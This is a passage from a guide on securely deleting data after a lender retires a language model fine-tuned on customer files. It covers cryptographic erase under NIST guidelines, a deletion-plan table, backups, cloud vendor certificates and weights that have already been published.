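Destroying only some copies of an encryption key achieves little. If the lender destroys 99 of 100 copies, whoever has the last one can read as much as before. The final revision of NIST's guidelines covers such copies in more detail than the 2014 version did. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST's announcement of the revision, says the new version clarifies when organisations may rely on keys managed outside the device.

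A drive may also report success after an error. In a sample manufacturer's statement in the draft, a drive that finds a defect where a key is stored tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. The lender should ask how its drives handle such errors before relying on this method.

### A deletion plan for a retired project

Suppose the lender fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 customer files, partly on a cloud vendor's machines, and has now retired it. It encrypted the project's files with their own key from the first day. Its written plan might look like this:

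| What is left | Owner | Trigger | Method | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original credit files | Records manager | End of the legal retention period for each file | Keep for now, then purge | Retention schedule, then deletion log |
| Loan decisions the model drafted | Records manager | 25 months after the applicant learns the decision | Keep with the application, then purge | Same as above |
| Exports and compressed copies | Data engineer | Closure of the project | Delete, then purge the drives | Search of all storage for matching files |
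| Fine-tuning and evaluation sets, including tokenised versions | Head of machine learning | Signed report on the final leakage tests | Delete, then destroy the project key | Key system's log and a second person's signature |
| Adapter, checkpoints and test models | Head of machine learning | Same report, with the service switched off | Delete, then destroy the project key | Inventory of every saved version, ticked off |
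| Caches on training machines | Infrastructure manager | Before anyone reuses or returns a machine | Purge the whole drive | Certificate with the drive's serial number |
| Training logs and other users' prompts and answers | Security manager | Six months after closure | Delete, then purge | Deletion log |
| Copies on laptops | Each engineer | Closure of the project | Delete, and purge the laptop before disposal | Scan and signed statement |
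| Backups | Backup administrator | 90 days after the last backup of the project | Let them expire, then confirm | Expiry report |
| Copies at the cloud vendor | Contract manager | End of the contract | Vendor deletes the files and destroys its keys | Vendor's certificate |

Before deletion begins, a lawyer should confirm in writing that no litigation hold applies. The leakage tests come next, because they need both the data and the weights. Destroying the project key comes last, after the records manager has confirmed that nobody needs to keep anything the key protects.

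Checkpoints are easy to miss, so the lender should list them from the training program's records instead of an engineer's memory. It should also look for copies in which someone has merged the adapter into the original model.

A cache is a temporary copy that a program keeps to save time. Training software often stores the tokenised dataset this way, in a folder the engineer did not choose. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the machine may already have written some of them to disk.

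Backups take the longest to clear. If the lender deletes the project's files on day 30 and keeps each nightly backup for 90 days, the last copy expires around day 120. Until then, the lender should not tell a customer that all her data is gone. If a server fails on day 60 and an administrator restores it from a backup made before day 30, the deleted files will come back. The lender therefore needs a list of what it has deleted so that it can repeat the deletions after any restoration. Destroying the project's encryption key would make the backed-up files unreadable immediately, unless the backups also contain the key.

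The Safeguards Rule requires the lender to choose capable service providers, bind them by contract to protect customer information, and reassess them periodically. That contract should therefore require a certificate. For a physical drive, the draft guidelines recommend recording the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, how someone verified the result, where the drive went next, and who signed and when. A cloud vendor usually cannot identify the drives that held a customer's files, so its certificate should instead name the storage accounts and keys and cover snapshots and subcontractors' copies. The vendor should sign only after the last backup has expired, and the certificate should give that expiry date.

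Even a perfect set of certificates cannot by itself prove that an organisation erased all its devices. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation tracks devices only when they reach the disposal stage, its records show only that it erased those devices. The lender can close this gap only by listing each dataset, checkpoint and drive when it first comes into use.

### How far a cloud customer can check

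A lender that deletes a file from cloud storage can easily confirm that the service no longer returns it, but it cannot inspect or physically destroy the provider's disks. The provider could also have copied the file without the lender being able to tell. The draft guidelines say that cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge cloud storage.

What the lender can prove about deletion depends mostly on who controls the encryption key. If the provider created the key and stores it, the lender has only a log entry and the provider's word. If the lender encrypts a file before uploading it and keeps the only key on its own hardware, it can destroy that key, and then it doesn't matter whether the provider deletes the file.

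That works well for an archived dataset, but a rented machine that trained on the data may have written an unencrypted copy to a cache or a crash report. Confidential computing reduces this risk if the lender examines the attested software for places where it saves unencrypted copies, although the physical attacks described earlier could defeat the check.

An outside auditor can also inspect how the provider destroys keys and retires drives. This is better evidence than the provider's promise, but an auditor usually examines a sample, which may not include the lender's files. The lender can run a small test by storing an invented customer's file, deleting it, and asking the provider to recover it after the last backup should have expired. If the provider recovers the file, its deletion process has failed, but being unable to recover it is only weak evidence that this one file was deleted.

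### Weights that are already public

None of these methods can recall weights that the lender has published. Each download is a complete copy that works without any connection to the lender, so the lender has no key to destroy or account to close. The lender can ask the hosting site to remove the file, but that only prevents new downloads. It can also ask people who downloaded the file to delete their copies, but it may not know who they are.

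Suppose 1,000 people downloaded the model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. It is even lower if we count copies that people passed on and new models they built from the weights.

If the lender wants others to run the model on their own machines, it could distribute encrypted weights that run only inside protected hardware, and release the key for a limited period to machines that pass an attestation check. It could then withdraw access by refusing to renew the key, as long as nobody had broken the protection and copied the weights. If it publishes the weights openly, it can't retrieve a customer's account number that a later leakage test finds in them.
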